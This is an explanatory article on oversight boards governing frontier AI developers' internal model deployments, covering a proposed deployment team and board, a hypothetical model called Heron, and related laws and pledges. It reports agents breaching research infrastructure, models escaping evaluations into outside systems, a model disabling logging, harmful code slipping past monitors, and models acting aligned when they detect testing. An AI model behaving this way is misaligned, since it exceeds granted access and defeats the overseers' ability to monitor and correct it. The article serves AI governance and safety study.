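# Oversight boards with authority over frontier developers' internal AI deployments

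## What internal deployment is and why a check on public release misses it

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, use a new model themselves before they sell it. Their engineers write software with it, their researchers have it run experiments, and both use it to help build its successor. Internal deployment means making a model available for use inside the company that built it, by staff or by other AI systems, whether or not the company ever releases it. An oversight board for internal deployment would know which models are running inside the company and be able to halt or restrict them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) proposed such a board in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written on behalf of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models.

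Internal deployment is hard to define because it overlaps in time with training and testing. In training, the developer adjusts the model's internal parameters until it performs well. In testing, staff set it tasks to find out what it can do and how it misbehaves. Internal deployment begins when somebody relies on the output. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) counts a system as internally deployed when it is performing tasks and generating value, but only for the organisation that made it. Public release (external deployment) then gives customers access to the model, and internal use usually continues.

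Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an example of internal deployment in which Claude models did research for Anthropic, their developer, with no customer involved. In April 2026 the company published the results of giving a group of Claude agents (models that work through many steps on their own, with tools) an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with one another. Anthropic scored the work by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric,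 and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

### How internal use differs from external use

The first of the three differences Kwon and Casper describe is how the company configures the model. Customers get a version that refuses harmful requests and has content filters and usage limits. Inside the company, researchers often use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. The internal version may also be allowed to do things that no customer's copy can, such as read the company's private code, write to experimental code or launch training runs.

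Internal deployment also gives people more access to the model and the model more access to other systems. A customer reaches the model through a metered and logged interface. An employee may be able to rewrite its standing instructions, loosen its behavioural guidelines or connect it to new tools, so one careless or malicious person can direct it towards something harmful. The model can also reach other AI systems. Developers link models so that one decides which others to call, and Kwon and Casper warn that such combinations can behave in ways that none of the parts would alone. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix. This would have been two or three days of human work, and it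 required letting Claude operate among live training runs.

Internal deployment also differs in what the model is used for. An outside customer's chatbot has little contact with sensitive systems, while a developer can apply its best model to detailed data about its users, to its own business strategy, or to AI research. Kwon and Casper's strongest point, about AI research, is that internal deployment affects everything the company later releases, because today's internal model shapes the next one.

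Outsiders cannot easily judge how closely any one developer fits this picture. Stix and colleagues call their own account of weaker internal safeguards speculative, and developers have since published evidence of real monitoring. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or some 20,000 in the month. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and passes the 50 or so most serious to human reviewers. Internal use can therefore have its own safeguards, but outsiders learn only what the developer chooses to disclose, without the user complaints, independent tests and press coverage that follow a public release.

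### How much of the work the models do

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The financial site 金融界, in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), reported later figures from the company's amended stock-market filing. According to the filing, Claude's share was over 90% in September, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Code volume is a poor measure of progress. When the multiple was eight, in the second quarter, Anthropic said it almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain, and the same caution applies even more to the multiple of 45.

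In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an automation index for its research as a whole, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records and message channels, sorted them into categories, and had Claude models investigate and rate how far AI carried out each one. In August Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, meaning that it did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervised. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous. This evidence is not ideal because Claude models rated their own contribution, but grading error alone is unlikely to explain so steep a rise.

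OpenAI measures running time instead. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every human workday in the company's research organisation as of mid-August; before June, the agents' total was below the humans'. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents still need human direction. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

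None of these figures establishes whether models are improving faster as a result. The best outside evidence on that comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, whose team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models are getting better at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they used to, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The speed-up estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other developers' models. Outsiders also cannot check it properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent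 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Too late, or never

Suppose a developer's safety committee can only approve or refuse public releases. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public, as Stix and colleagues note. If the committee voted at the end of such a period, staff would already have spent half a year using the model to write code and run experiments, with whatever permissions they chose to give it.

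Six months also brings more progress than it used to. Stix and colleagues work through a hypothetical case, starting from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, so that the same performance takes a third of the computing after one year. If an internal model raised that rate to ninefold, a figure they chose for illustration, an ordinary year's progress would take six months, because two threefold improvements make a ninefold one. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is also a doubled pace, though METR measured performance on well-defined tasks rather than algorithmic efficiency. At that pace, a developer would make what used to be a year's progress during a six-month wait for the release vote.

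A board overseeing internal deployment also has no single, fixed model to vote on. A company has to settle on one version to meet a release schedule, but internally, staff can keep retraining a model, creating variants and connecting it to other systems, with no natural point to stop and assess the whole system.

The trouble can also start earlier than any release process would look. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July it shut down the service that runs its training environments, then restored it under much tighter restrictions, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. A release committee would have had nothing to vote on. (Neither, quite possibly, would a board that acts only when a model passes from training into internal use, which is a reason not to draw that line too sharply.)

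A release vote may also never happen. Stix and colleagues give two reasons a developer might keep its best model to itself. The model can do the work of AI researchers, the company's scarcest staff, and competitors cannot learn from or build on a model they cannot use. They point to Safe Superintelligence, which has said its only product will be a superintelligent system, implying that it will keep every earlier system internal. The commercial incentive is no longer limited to such unusual companies. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's stock-market filing as a business plan built on AI that improves AI, and as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

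Safety concerns are now another reason to keep models internal. On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios published Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen anonymous sources. The sources said that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, and that internal tests have shown these models to be difficult or impossible to contain. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones. Mills reports no decision by either company. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

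That reply is correct, and it shows what is wrong with a veto over release alone. A committee that refuses to release a model because nobody can control it has prevented customers from misusing it, but the model stays at work inside the company, possibly with wider permissions than any customer would have granted it. There is a case for somewhat looser restrictions on internal use, as Kwon and Casper acknowledge, because the company knows its employees and controls the environment. But that case concerns misuse by strangers, and it is much weaker for a model that causes harm on its own.

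### The two harms the proposals have in mind

A model is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended. Stix and colleagues worry most about a misaligned model that schemes, meaning that it pursues its goals covertly while appearing to cooperate. Once inside the research process, it could sabotage safety work, alter the systems that monitor it or influence the training of its successors, and each success would bring it more trust and computing power. Their scenario is hypothetical, and when they wrote, the evidence of scheming came from controlled tests in which models schemed incompetently. OpenAI's July incident makes the scenario more credible, because agents did get into infrastructure they should have left alone. It does not establish scheming, since an agent can break a barrier just to finish a task.

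The other harm could occur even if the model behaves as intended. A company, or a few people at the top of one, could use internal AI to gain economic or even political power without anyone outside noticing. If the gains come from better software, the company may not need to build new data centres, which outsiders could notice. Stix and colleagues extend this scenario to a small group using AI to seize control of a government. The argument is an extrapolation, and no known case supports it yet. It still matters for the design of a board, because in this scenario the board would have to restrain the company's own leaders.

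### Who makes decisions inside a developer

Any new oversight body would have to fit into a company's existing legal structure. The board of directors is a small group that legally governs the company and can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Directors do not run the business day to day, and they depend heavily on what executives tell them. A board committee is a group of directors with a particular task, such as overseeing the accounts or safety. The full board gives the committee its authority and can usually widen or withdraw it.

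Anthropic and the company through which OpenAI runs its business are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. This structure legally allows directors to put safety ahead of profit in a given case, but it doesn't specify when they should, and it doesn't by itself make it anyone's job to check on internal models.

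A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. These policies can cover internal use. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI required staff to run its Astra model only in higher-security research environments, after preliminary evidence that the model might have hacking capabilities that the company's framework classes as critical. But someone has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and informed people can disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

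An oversight board could make that ruling. Its usefulness would depend on whether it decides on every new internal use or only the cases that executives bring to it; what it sees of the models, the test results and the incidents; what it can stop, and how quickly; and who controls it, meaning who picks its members and who can remove them after a decision that costs the company money.

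## The proposal for an internal deployment team and an overseeing board

Stix and colleagues propose adding two bodies to a frontier developer. The Internal Deployment Team (IDT), a group of employees, would test a model before the company uses it internally, place restrictions on it and write a report. The Internal Deployment Overseeing Board (IDOB), which is independent, would read the report and make the final decision on whether the company may use the model internally. If it approves, the board would also write the policy on who can use the model and for what.

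Dividing the work this way deals with a practical problem. Only people who handle a frontier model every day can test it properly, but they work for the company that wants to use it. A panel that meets occasionally could not run the tests, but it can judge the results, and its members have not spent a year building the model. The proposal cites precedents from biology, chemistry, nuclear power and aviation, where strict rules on handling dangerous products apply before they reach the market, and even if they never do.

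The two bodies belong to one of five recommendations, which Stix and colleagues call "stackable" because each adds a layer of defence to the others. The other four are safety frameworks that cover internal use, policies on who may use a model, disclosure of selected information to cleared staff and government agencies, and emergency plans drawn up with governments. The board therefore doesn't have to catch every problem, but it does have to make the decision, which no other layer does.

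### The three documents

The frontier safety framework comes first because it determines when the procedure starts. Developers already publish these policies, and Stix and colleagues want them to cover internal use explicitly, with "tripwires" (results that oblige the company to act) and commitments about how the company will respond. They also want two kinds of test before internal use begins. A test for scheming gives the model a chance to pursue a goal covertly, for instance by switching off a monitor, and records whether it does so. A control test measures whether the company's monitoring and restrictions would stop the model if it were hostile.

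A safety framework can establish that a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards without specifying which employees may use it. The internal usage policy does this by sorting people into tiers according to what their work requires and, possibly, their security clearance, and attaching conditions to each tier. It also has to cover other AI systems as users, since Stix and colleagues are especially worried about models that call on other models without a person in between. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of uses a developer might prohibit: putting code into live products without human involvement, reading customer data unsupervised, or modifying the model's own weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

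The oversight framework sets up the IDT and the IDOB, lays down their procedures, and makes them responsible for applying and enforcing the rules in the other documents through technical monitoring and human review. Without the framework, the managers who want to use a model would also interpret the restrictions on it.

### One model through the procedure

Suppose a developer is training a model called Heron. The developer's research division wants Heron agents to write training code and launch experiments overnight. Near the end of training, routine checks show that Heron can finish, without help, research tasks that take an engineer several days. The company's safety framework lists that ability as a tripwire, so reaching it starts the procedure.

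The IDT now tests Heron. In one test, the team asks it to fix a bug in a program and gives it access to the program's logging tool. Heron disables the tool in 4 runs out of 1,000. It may have done so to hide something or because the logging was in the way, and the team cannot tell which. In the control tests, staff instruct a copy of Heron to slip harmful code past the company's monitor, and it succeeds in 3% of attempts. The team then bars Heron from working on the code that trains its successor and requires a person to approve every training run before Heron launches it.

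Next the team writes its report. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) offers a structure that would suit this report, although it was designed for reports to regulators. It divides the risk from a misbehaving model into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the model's capabilities. Evidence about motive comes from tests that tempt the model to misbehave, logs of past misbehaviour and attempts to read the model's internal workings. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and on how well the company monitors it. According to the paper, harm requires all three, so a developer can argue that a model is safe by ruling out any one. Heron clearly has the means, and the logging result leaves its motives in doubt. The case for using it therefore depends on the restrictions and the monitor, which limit its opportunity.

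The report goes to the IDOB, which can demand the records behind it and question outside experts. The obvious question here is whether the 3% rate is tolerable. A specialist in monitoring might answer that it is if Heron gets a few dozen attempts a week, but not if it gets thousands. The board could refuse the deployment, and Heron would stay in the test environment. In this case it agrees, and writes a usage policy based on the expert's answer: 40 named engineers, a weekly cap on the number of tasks, no access to the successor's training code, and no use of Heron by other AI systems.

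Some months later, the research division asks to use Heron to review code for the next model. This would remove one of the restrictions that the original argument depended on, so the IDT runs new tests and the board later reviews the matter again. The answer could well be more or less favorable this time, because the company now also has months of logs from real work.

Parts of this already happen. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview before making it widely available to staff. An early version was in internal use from 24 February 2026, and Delaney and colleagues point out that the public announcement came six weeks later, on 7 April. A developer can evidently delay broad internal use for testing, but a day is very little time to run tests, write them up, consult an outside expert and convene a board.

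### What the proposal leaves open

Stix and colleagues present their framework as a first prototype, and they do not specify how the board votes. If members voted four to three to let Heron run outside the test environment, the vote would pass under a simple majority but fail under a two-thirds rule. The framework also has no rule for ties, which would matter less if the proposal said explicitly that a model stays off until the board agrees.

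The proposal also sets no deadline for the board's decisions. Without one, the board can block a model by not meeting, which would give management a good reason to bypass it. If the deadline is very short, members will only have time to read the team's summary. The right length has also changed since the proposal came out. Its example of a long internal period was the six months for GPT-4. For GPT-5, according to Delaney and colleagues, outside testers had three weeks before the public launch, though OpenAI may have been testing it internally for longer. A board that took two months to review each model might have been tolerable for GPT-4, but it would have been the main cause of delay to the company's research by the time of GPT-5.

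Appeals are a harder problem. A board can be too strict or too lenient, and a research division that thinks the board misread the monitoring data should be able to appeal. If the chief executive decides the appeal, however, the board's decision is only advice. To avoid this, the appeal could go back to the same board with new evidence or to a second panel, but the proposal does not specify which.

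The proposal's largest gap is the lack of a procedure for open disagreement between the IDOB and the company's leadership, when the IDOB would matter most. Suppose the chief executive believes that a rival is three months ahead and that Heron would close the distance, but the IDOB refuses permission. Its decision is final on paper, but the proposal has no rule on whether the chief executive must agree in writing to comply, or whether the board of directors or anyone outside the company must be told about the dispute.

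### A report written by employees

Nearly everything the IDOB knows about Heron comes from the IDT. The board can ask for more, but it needs some idea of what to ask for. Kwon and Casper describe the same difficulty for regulators, who may have a legal right to code, training data and weights "on request" but be unable to use it because nobody has told them which internal systems exist. Board members are closer to the company than regulators are, but still far removed from the people running the tests.

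Members of the IDT could face pressure because they work alongside the researchers waiting for the model and their careers depend on the same executives. They are more likely to skip a test than to fabricate results. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish information about internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely, since they would have to disclose what they found. A manager who knows that every bad result goes to a board that can block deployment has a similar reason to run only a few familiar tests.

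Capable and honest staff also miss things. David Rein, who works for METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This was one exercise at one company, and its significance depends on how serious the flaws were. Still, three weeks of one outsider's time is a small expense for a frontier developer, and a report to the IDOB written without such an exercise would have overstated the strength of those defences.

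The most troubling possibility is that the model misleads the testers. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that extensive reasoning about oversight emerged naturally during the training of frontier models, and that models appear more aligned when they reason this way. If Heron behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, the IDT could do everything right and still give the board a false report. In its research on scheming, Apollo has since prioritized studying how scheming arises over evaluations, because tests of current models cannot show what the next generation will do. Its 2025 design depends on such tests, and making the board more independent would not help with this problem.

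In the design's defence, every board relies on reports from people it does not employ, and company directors manage to govern on that basis. But directors usually have a second source, such as an outside auditor. The IDOB's right to consult experts is a start, but an expert who only answers questions about the IDT's report has the same material as the board. It would be much better if the expert could test the model. Developers have shown that they can allow this. Charnock and colleagues note that four of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR examine their strongest internal models for a single assessment of internal-use risk across the companies.

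The board's dependence on employees matters more for some harms than for others. When the danger is misalignment, executives have some reason to let the IDT speak freely, because they do not want a model that sabotages their own research. But if the danger is that a few people at the top use the model to gain power, the board's information would come from staff whom those same people can promote or dismiss.

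### Triggers that never fire

The IDOB acts only after a model has met a predefined trigger. Some filter is unavoidable, because developers constantly produce experimental versions and no board could rule on all of them. But the company writes the triggers into its own safety framework, and its staff judge whether a model has met them. METR's disagreement with Anthropic over whether the July models had crossed an early warning threshold shows how much room for judgement this leaves.

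Gradual change is harder to deal with than a badly chosen threshold. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then trains further every day in February and connects to new tools. By March the system may be able to do substantially more, although no single change looked important enough to report. Heron could change in the same way after its approval, until the company was running a considerably more powerful model than the board had approved.

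One remedy is to base the trigger on what a system does. Kwon and Casper suggest asking whether the company relies on the system's work, whether the system reaches sensitive infrastructure, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Heron would meet all three criteria by the spring. But someone inside the company has to report these facts, and outsiders can't easily check them. A threshold based on the total computing used to run the model would be much harder to manipulate, though it might track the risk poorly. A harmless model that summarises meetings for the whole company could reach the threshold long before a dangerous one that forty people use.

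Charnock and colleagues would have developers report whenever their use of internal models changes significantly, and every 90 days regardless. Their definition of a significant change draws on Delaney and colleagues, who would require a new report when something undermines the developer's earlier argument that the model was safe. The report would also include new uses in sensitive work, even if the developer thought the earlier argument still covered them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that staff may rush frequent reports or fill them in badly.

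Both papers are about reporting, but the fixed date would improve the IDOB. A board that reviews every important internal model once a quarter would find the altered Heron within three months, even if no one inside the company thought the changes worth mentioning. Three months is a long time at the present pace of research, but it is much better than waiting for a trigger that may never occur.

The definition of internal deployment could also exclude some models from the board's authority. Stix and colleagues define it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock and colleagues drop "exclusively" because many models that do safety-critical work inside a developer are also sold to customers. Taken literally, the original wording would end the board's authority over Heron on the day the company released it, even though internal copies would still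 be writing training code. The oversight framework should state outright that an internal copy with fewer safeguards and wider permissions is a different system from the one customers get. That is a fair reading of the original wording, but a company trying to avoid oversight would not adopt it. Delaney and colleagues' definition addresses this by including released models whenever the internal version has greater capabilities, wider access or weaker filters.

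### A board that others can overrule

Stix and colleagues warn that an external board fails if others can disband or overrule it. The proposal offers two options for the board's membership, and choosing members from outside the company makes them less dependent on its executives. But if the company's directors created the board by resolution, they can normally abolish it by passing another, whoever its members are.

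The caveat is right and may understate the difficulty. If a company overrules a board, members can resign and newspapers can report why. A company that wanted to avoid the IDOB would find it easier not to convene it. For example, it could classify Heron as still in testing while researchers relied on its output every day. Kwon and Casper observe that a system speeding up the development of its successor is "R&D" by the organisation's own description but operational by function, so the company could use that label without lying. Board members would therefore need the right to open a case themselves, because protection against dismissal doesn't help if they never receive the report.

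### What later work kept and what it changed

Later writers have mostly accepted the diagnosis in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, but neither they nor Apollo Research have done much to develop the two bodies it proposes. Apollo's *An Overview of Our Current Governance Efforts* includes two follow-up projects, neither of which redesigns the IDT or the IDOB. The first, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), is a legal analysis by Apollo's Matteo Pistillo that sets out arguments for applying the European Union's AI law to models that never leave the company. The second is an opinion article in *TIME*, written with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that concentrates on transparency.

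Apollo has since shifted its attention to the automation of AI research, including "AI Handoff", its term for people passing significant decision-making power to AI systems. *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development*, which it published in June 2026, traces how using AI in research could end with humans losing control. In September and October Apollo turned to embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators get deep and lasting access to a developer, check specific claims about its models and report publicly. These are a good way to address the weakness of a report written by employees, because an embedded evaluator could repeat the IDT's tests on Heron or run the ones the team left out. The IDOB would still be needed, because an evaluator reports its findings and somebody else has to decide what to do about them.

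Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, look to government for the missing outside view. They recommend that the US government expand its evaluations of internal models and give developers intelligence support against theft and sabotage. Their proposal differs from the one for a company board largely because they are concerned with hostile states, and a board that can restrict what Heron does still has no way of knowing which foreign service is trying to steal it.

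The risk report proposed by Delaney and colleagues is the closest counterpart to the internal deployment team's half of the design. Whenever a developer begins using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it would have to explain in writing why this is safe. Their guide sets a standard for that argument and is written mainly for safety teams, but also for regulators and auditors. It does not create a body inside the company that can reject the argument and block the model's use.

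Charnock and colleagues list oversight bodies among the existing proposals but focus on disclosure instead. They decline to say which part of a company should handle disclosure because, they argue, developers' structures differ too much for one arrangement to suit them all. The same objection applies to the IDT and the IDOB, and it has some merit. A developer with a strong safety committee might do better to give that committee new powers than to create a rival body. But the objection does not justify leaving deployment decisions with the managers who want to use the model.

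Charnock and colleagues concede that disclosure also has a weakness, since a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check. They think the temptation is small because published safety frameworks create a written record that regulators can later hold against the company. By then, Heron could already have spent months writing the code that trains its successor.

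## What pledges and laws ask of a company's own board

A developer that does not want outsiders ruling on Heron could give the decision to its own directors. They already have authority over the chief executive, so the company would only need to form a board committee and define its job. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six American companies promised to form such committees when they signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*.

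### What the six companies promised

The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had committed to it before.

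The Accord has four layers of checks, and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording. Staff monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, particularly around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems or reach them in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. At the top, an independent committee of the board of directors has to "oversee and receive reports from the teams operating the controls" and from the internal and external auditors, and to "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

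This committee would have better sources than Apollo's overseeing board, which learned nearly everything it knew about Heron from one team of employees. If the internal team reported that Heron got harmful code past the monitor in 3% of attempts, and the outside auditor measured 10%, the directors would know they had to investigate, even though they might not know which figure was right.

It is much less clear what the committee could do next, because the Accord gives it no express power to stop anything. It has no right to approve a model before staff use it or to order one switched off. One could reasonably argue that the duty to ensure remediation implies such a power, since directors can't guarantee a repair if executives are free to ignore them. But a company could also claim to comply if its committee asked for a repair and heard at the next meeting that work was under way, while Heron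 went on writing training code. The duty also starts only after somebody has identified a problem, whereas Apollo's board would have to approve internal use before it began.

The Accord goes further than a check on public release, because the monitoring covers training as well as deployment. But it doesn't mention internal use by name, so a company could take "deployment" to mean release to customers. Neither "training" nor "deployment" would then cover a finished model that only employees use. The promise about hacking is harder to avoid. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects that promise to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI about models that had reached beyond their test environments. In four of Anthropic's cases, Claude models got onto the internet during evaluations and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.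 No customer was using the models at the time, so a promise limited to released products would not have covered the incidents that prompted it.

### Dates without penalties

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

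The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If a company hires its auditor on the last permitted day, the auditor will have one month before the committee is due to meet, which is hardly enough to learn how a frontier developer's monitoring works, let alone test it. At their first meeting, the directors will probably have a timetable, a set of new standards and the internal team's own account of its progress. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, writes that the companies have not defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are supposed to monitor.

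Neither the Accord nor the December schedule sets a penalty for missing a date or names anyone who could impose one. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Its leaders have nevertheless told AI companies that they will not tolerate late notification of incidents or inadequate corrective action, according to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). Companies that want the administration's help with data centres have some reason to listen, but this political pressure could disappear when the administration's priorities change.

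The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. If Congress enacted the current wording, companies would have to have a board committee, but it would still have no express power to halt a model. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, though the meeting did start a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race between developers would reduce the risks.

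### What the law already requires

European rules come closest to requiring a dedicated oversight body. The European Union's AI Act obliges companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms such as a loss of human control over AI. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show that they comply in another way. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security, while Meta refused to sign any part of the Code.

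One of that chapter's commitments covers who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. A large developer counts as meeting it if, among other things, it gives oversight to a committee of its supervisory board, such as a risk or audit committee, or to "suitable independent bodies" such as councils. Either a director committee or something like Apollo's overseeing board would qualify. The company should also make at least one executive responsible for supporting and monitoring its risk management, and that executive cannot be in charge of research or product development. This is a sensible rule, since the head of research is the person most likely to want Heron deployed quickly.

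Signatories of the Code also agree to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. "Using" could well cover Heron. But the rule binds the company as a whole, and executives can make the judgement themselves as long as the oversight committee supervises the process.

How far any of this applies to a model that stays inside the company is disputed. The AI Act mostly governs models that a company places on the European market, and Apollo's legal analysis had to argue for a broader reading. The position is clearer for a model that the company later sells, because the Code's risk management covers a model's whole life, including the months before release.

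California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies in full to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of these internal risks.

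The law lets the company choose who makes the decisions. The framework must describe "internal governance practices", but a developer could satisfy this with a committee of managers. The law involves directors mainly through its whistleblower rules. Large developers must have an anonymous channel for employees who believe the company's activities pose a catastrophic danger, and must pass these reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding any whom the employee accuses. A director could therefore learn about a badly supervised internal model even if no manager reported it. The law does not specify what the director must then do.

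Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework also faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This matters for an oversight board because a company whose framework requires a committee's approval before any model enters internal use would break the law by skipping the vote. The fine is trivial for these companies, but a public case brought by the state's attorney general would be more serious.

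New York's RAISE Act, whose amended version applies from 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million. Like California's law, the act lets the company choose which of its people or committees decide on internal use.

Under the general company law of Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated, directors must also make a good-faith effort to set up some system for monitoring the company's central risks, and must not ignore the warnings it produces. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The shareholder alleged that the board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for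 hearing about food safety. A lawyer could argue that control of internal models is as central to a frontier developer as food safety is to an ice-cream maker.

Directors can satisfy this duty with a mediocre monitoring system, and shareholders rarely win lawsuits over it. Damages go to the company for its own losses, so the duty offers little protection against harm that falls mostly on other people. It does give directors a personal reason to want a safety committee that meets regularly and keeps minutes.

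### Directors or outside experts

Directors have a clear advantage over an external board in legal authority. A Delaware board can give a committee nearly all of its powers. If the resolution that creates the committee includes a power to halt internal use, an executive who keeps Heron running after the committee says no is defying the board. An external board has only the authority the company grants it by contract, by resolution or in its founding charter, and if executives ignore a ruling, its members may have to ask the directors to enforce it.

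The committee's authority, however, is only as secure as its directors' positions. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he could replace the directors on a committee meant to restrain him, even if they were independent of management in the usual sense.

An external board has an advantage in expertise. Companies tend to choose directors who have run businesses, managed money or served in government. Few of them could say whether a 3% failure rate in Heron's monitor is tolerable, or notice that the team had tested only the easy attacks. A company can partly fix this by appointing a technical director, as OpenAI did when it chose the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter to chair its Safety and Security Committee. The other directors can hire advisers, and Delaware law protects directors who rely on them in good faith. But one specialist among several generalists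 has a lot of influence and nobody to catch his mistakes. An external board could have specialists in monitoring, computer security and biology who challenge one another.

Lack of time may be the directors' worst problem. They usually have other jobs, and they must also deal with accounts, pay, lawsuits and, at Anthropic, newly listed shares. A committee that met once a quarter could have held no meetings in the six weeks between the first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview and its public announcement. The Accord's schedule sets a date for one meeting but no frequency for later ones. A company could pay external experts to be available every week, or even full time, but an external panel that met only twice a year would be no faster than the directors.

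Independent directors can also have conflicts of interest. Under American stock-exchange rules, a director can count as independent while owning shares in the company, and companies commonly pay directors partly in shares. A committee member who votes to halt Heron for three months may therefore reduce her own wealth. She also helped approve the strategy and budget that depend on Heron. The company's public benefit status allows her to put safety first but doesn't require it.

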